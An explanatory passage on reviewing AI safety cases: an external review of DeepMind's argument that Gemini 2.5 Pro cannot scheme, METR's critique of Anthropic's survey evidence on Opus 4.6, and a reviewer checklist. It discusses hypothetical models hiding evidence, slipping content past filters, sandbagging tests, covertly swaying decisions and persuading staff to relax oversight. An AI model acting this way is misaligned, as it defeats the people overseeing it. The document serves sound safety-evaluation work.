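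Some regulators ask authors to challenge their own safety cases. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says a safety case should include its weaknesses and the places where it may be optimistic. An author who must list weaknesses will probably find some, though perhaps not the worst. The guide also warns against too much pessimism, and that warning applies to reviewers too. A reviewer who sets out to show that a system is unsafe can always find something to object to, and a long list of objections can be as misleading as a long list of passed tests. Reviewers should therefore estimate how much each objection would change the risk.

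Both sides want somebody to try to find faults in the safety argument, so they disagree less than it seems. Leveson is right that a safety case's author should not be relied on to do this. The defence of safety cases holds only where a challenger has enough time, skill and access, and can delay the decision. The Nimrod's safety case also received official scrutiny, but that scrutiny failed.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

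In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice when they examined an argument that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. DeepMind said that a model would need two abilities to do such harm, *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, which is an understanding of what it is and how people are using and watching it. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

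Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, roughly four months of one person's work in total. Each began by reading it alone and writing down doubts. Together they then asked what the argument covered and which decision it supported, drew a diagram of the system, and worked out for themselves how the system could lead to severe harm. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

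#### Missing definitions and analysis

DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and in another paper it had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. DeepMind also said that the argument covered "internal deployment", without saying whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Its main claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the evidence was only about harm through scheming.

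DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis either. It described three kinds of sabotage (of code, of research and of people's decisions) but did not rate their severity or probability. The reviewers accept that a fuller analysis may exist inside the company. They also found routes to harm themselves, some of which involve no scheming. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent wide permissions on a live system. The agent changes a setting, a colleague approves the change, and cloud services fail for hospitals and airlines. DeepMind's main claim covers such accidents, though the company could reply that it never meant to include them.

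#### Two abilities or one

DeepMind held that a schemer needs both abilities, so it had to show only that one was missing. If it was 90% sure that each was missing, and the chances of being wrong about each were independent, it could be 99% sure (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) that at least one was missing.

The reviewers think that either stealth or awareness of its situation may be enough on its own. If a model has only stealth, staff can supply much of the awareness, for instance by putting internal documents in its instructions. A model that understands its situation but has no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that both are missing. With the same evidence, it can be only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% sure of that, so the chance that it is wrong rises from 1% to 19%.

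DeepMind set the bar at top human stealth on the grounds that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The second loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, so neither is a clear counterexample to a claim about sabotage. Still, they show how much damage one approved change can do, and a saboteur could make a change that looks like a mistake. The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader deliberately hid enormous bets from his managers, and the bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008.

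#### What the tests supported

DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with good situational awareness would still fail any one kind of test half the time, perhaps because it gives up too soon. The chance that it would fail all of them is 1 in 2,048 with eleven independent tests, but 1 in 8 with three.

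The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave the argument real support. In one, the model has to hide evidence of its actions, and in the other it has to get forbidden content past a filter. Two other tests were weak evidence against the argument. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities as DeepMind had measured them, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model alone, while the reviewers' diagram of a working system has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve actions. Memory, for example, could let a model learn about its situation over many sessions, but nearly all the tests used a single session.

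#### Doubts that DeepMind already had

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised itself. For instance, it had acknowledged that AI can act faster than its overseers, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, and that it had compared the model with very few humans. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk each doubt added or explain why that risk was acceptable.

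This is a serious fault, but admitting ten doubts is much better than hiding them. The reviewers praise DeepMind for being unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of its weaknesses. They also call the tests thoughtful and commend the decision to release them publicly. They think the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers' paper contains no reply from the company.

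How much the findings matter depends on what DeepMind used the argument for. The reviewers could not tell whether it had supported the decision to deploy the model or was only research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. It is normal for a research paper to lack a full hazard analysis, but if DeepMind did rely on the argument for deployment, the undefined harm and the unexplained doubts would each have been a good reason to send it back.

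The study also supports the reviewers' findings more strongly than their method. They admit that many of the problems were obvious at the first reading, once they had pooled everyone's notes. A formal exercise in weighing the evidence produced nothing they could use directly, though the two people who did it found it instructive. Some good points from the first reading never got a full analysis, such as the point that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. A developer with only a week could probably get much of the benefit by having several qualified people read the argument separately.

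### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In a May 2026 review, METR agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report but found that the report did not adequately support it. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind was very low. Most of its tests had saturated, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

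METR found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even if every employee chose "Unlikely", the result could not show that the chance was very low.

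Five of the 16 gave some other answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The method was biased in any case, because some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, and nobody asked them. If correcting mistakes can only lower the estimate, the final figure will tend to be too low.

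The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also objected to the argument itself, because research could speed up dramatically without being fully automated if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction.

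METR could still agree with the conclusion because it had other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. An invented calculation shows how different the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that Opus 4.6 could automate research. If it could, the survey might still have come out the same way 60% of the time, compared with 90% if it could not. The survey then lowers the suspicion only to

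(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 6.9%.

Suppose also that a model with this ability would have had only a 2% chance of getting through METR's tests and months of public use without showing it, and that a model without the ability would certainly have shown nothing. The probability that the model has the ability then falls to 0.15%. The conclusion is therefore very probably true, although the survey is poor evidence for it.

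For each major claim, METR rates whether the information is adequate and whether the reasoning is rigorous, and then separately states whether it agrees. A developer can act on each rating. If METR had published only its agreement, Anthropic could have relied on the same survey for its next model, for which the claim might not hold.

METR's outside evidence appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence than it had published, which helped, but METR still thought it needed evidence from elsewhere. A weak safety argument can reach a correct conclusion by luck, so METR's agreement in May does not show that the February report was a sufficient basis for calling the risk very low at the time.

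METR wrote two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey. The updated version leaves out the criticism of the miscounted answer. METR recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Writing both versions is a sensible way to let a developer fix a mistake while keeping a record of it.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but METR still has to take some of what a developer tells it on trust.

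### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should first look for faults that would make the rest of the work pointless. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis before continuing.

1. List the hazards yourself before you read the author's list, because a single team or method misses whole kinds of hazard.
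2. Find out which version, use and decision the argument covers, since evidence about an earlier model may no longer apply.
3. Check that someone with the authority to accept the risk defined the harm and set the limit before the results came in.
4. Read the exclusions, and do not treat a risk that is out of scope as a low one.
5. Check that each entry describes a route to harm and keeps test findings apart from real events.
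6. Make sure that each severity and probability refer to the same harm, and that phrases like "very low" come with a number and a unit.
7. Add up all the entries that lead to the same harm, in case the author has split one hazard into several small ones.
8. Ask for proof that every safeguard runs everywhere the author takes credit for it.
9. Ask how well each safeguard works on the events that the others miss.
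10. Look for new hazards that the safeguards create, including people who check less carefully because they trust them.
11. Where a test found nothing, ask how many independent trials it included and whether it would have caught the fault.
12. Compare the system in the tests with the one in use, including its tools, permissions and users.
13. Find the claim that most of the others depend on, and spend the most time on it.
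14. For every doubt that remains, ask how much risk it adds and why the author accepts it.
15. Ask what would reopen each entry, and who is watching for it.
16. Give one verdict on the argument and another on the conclusion.
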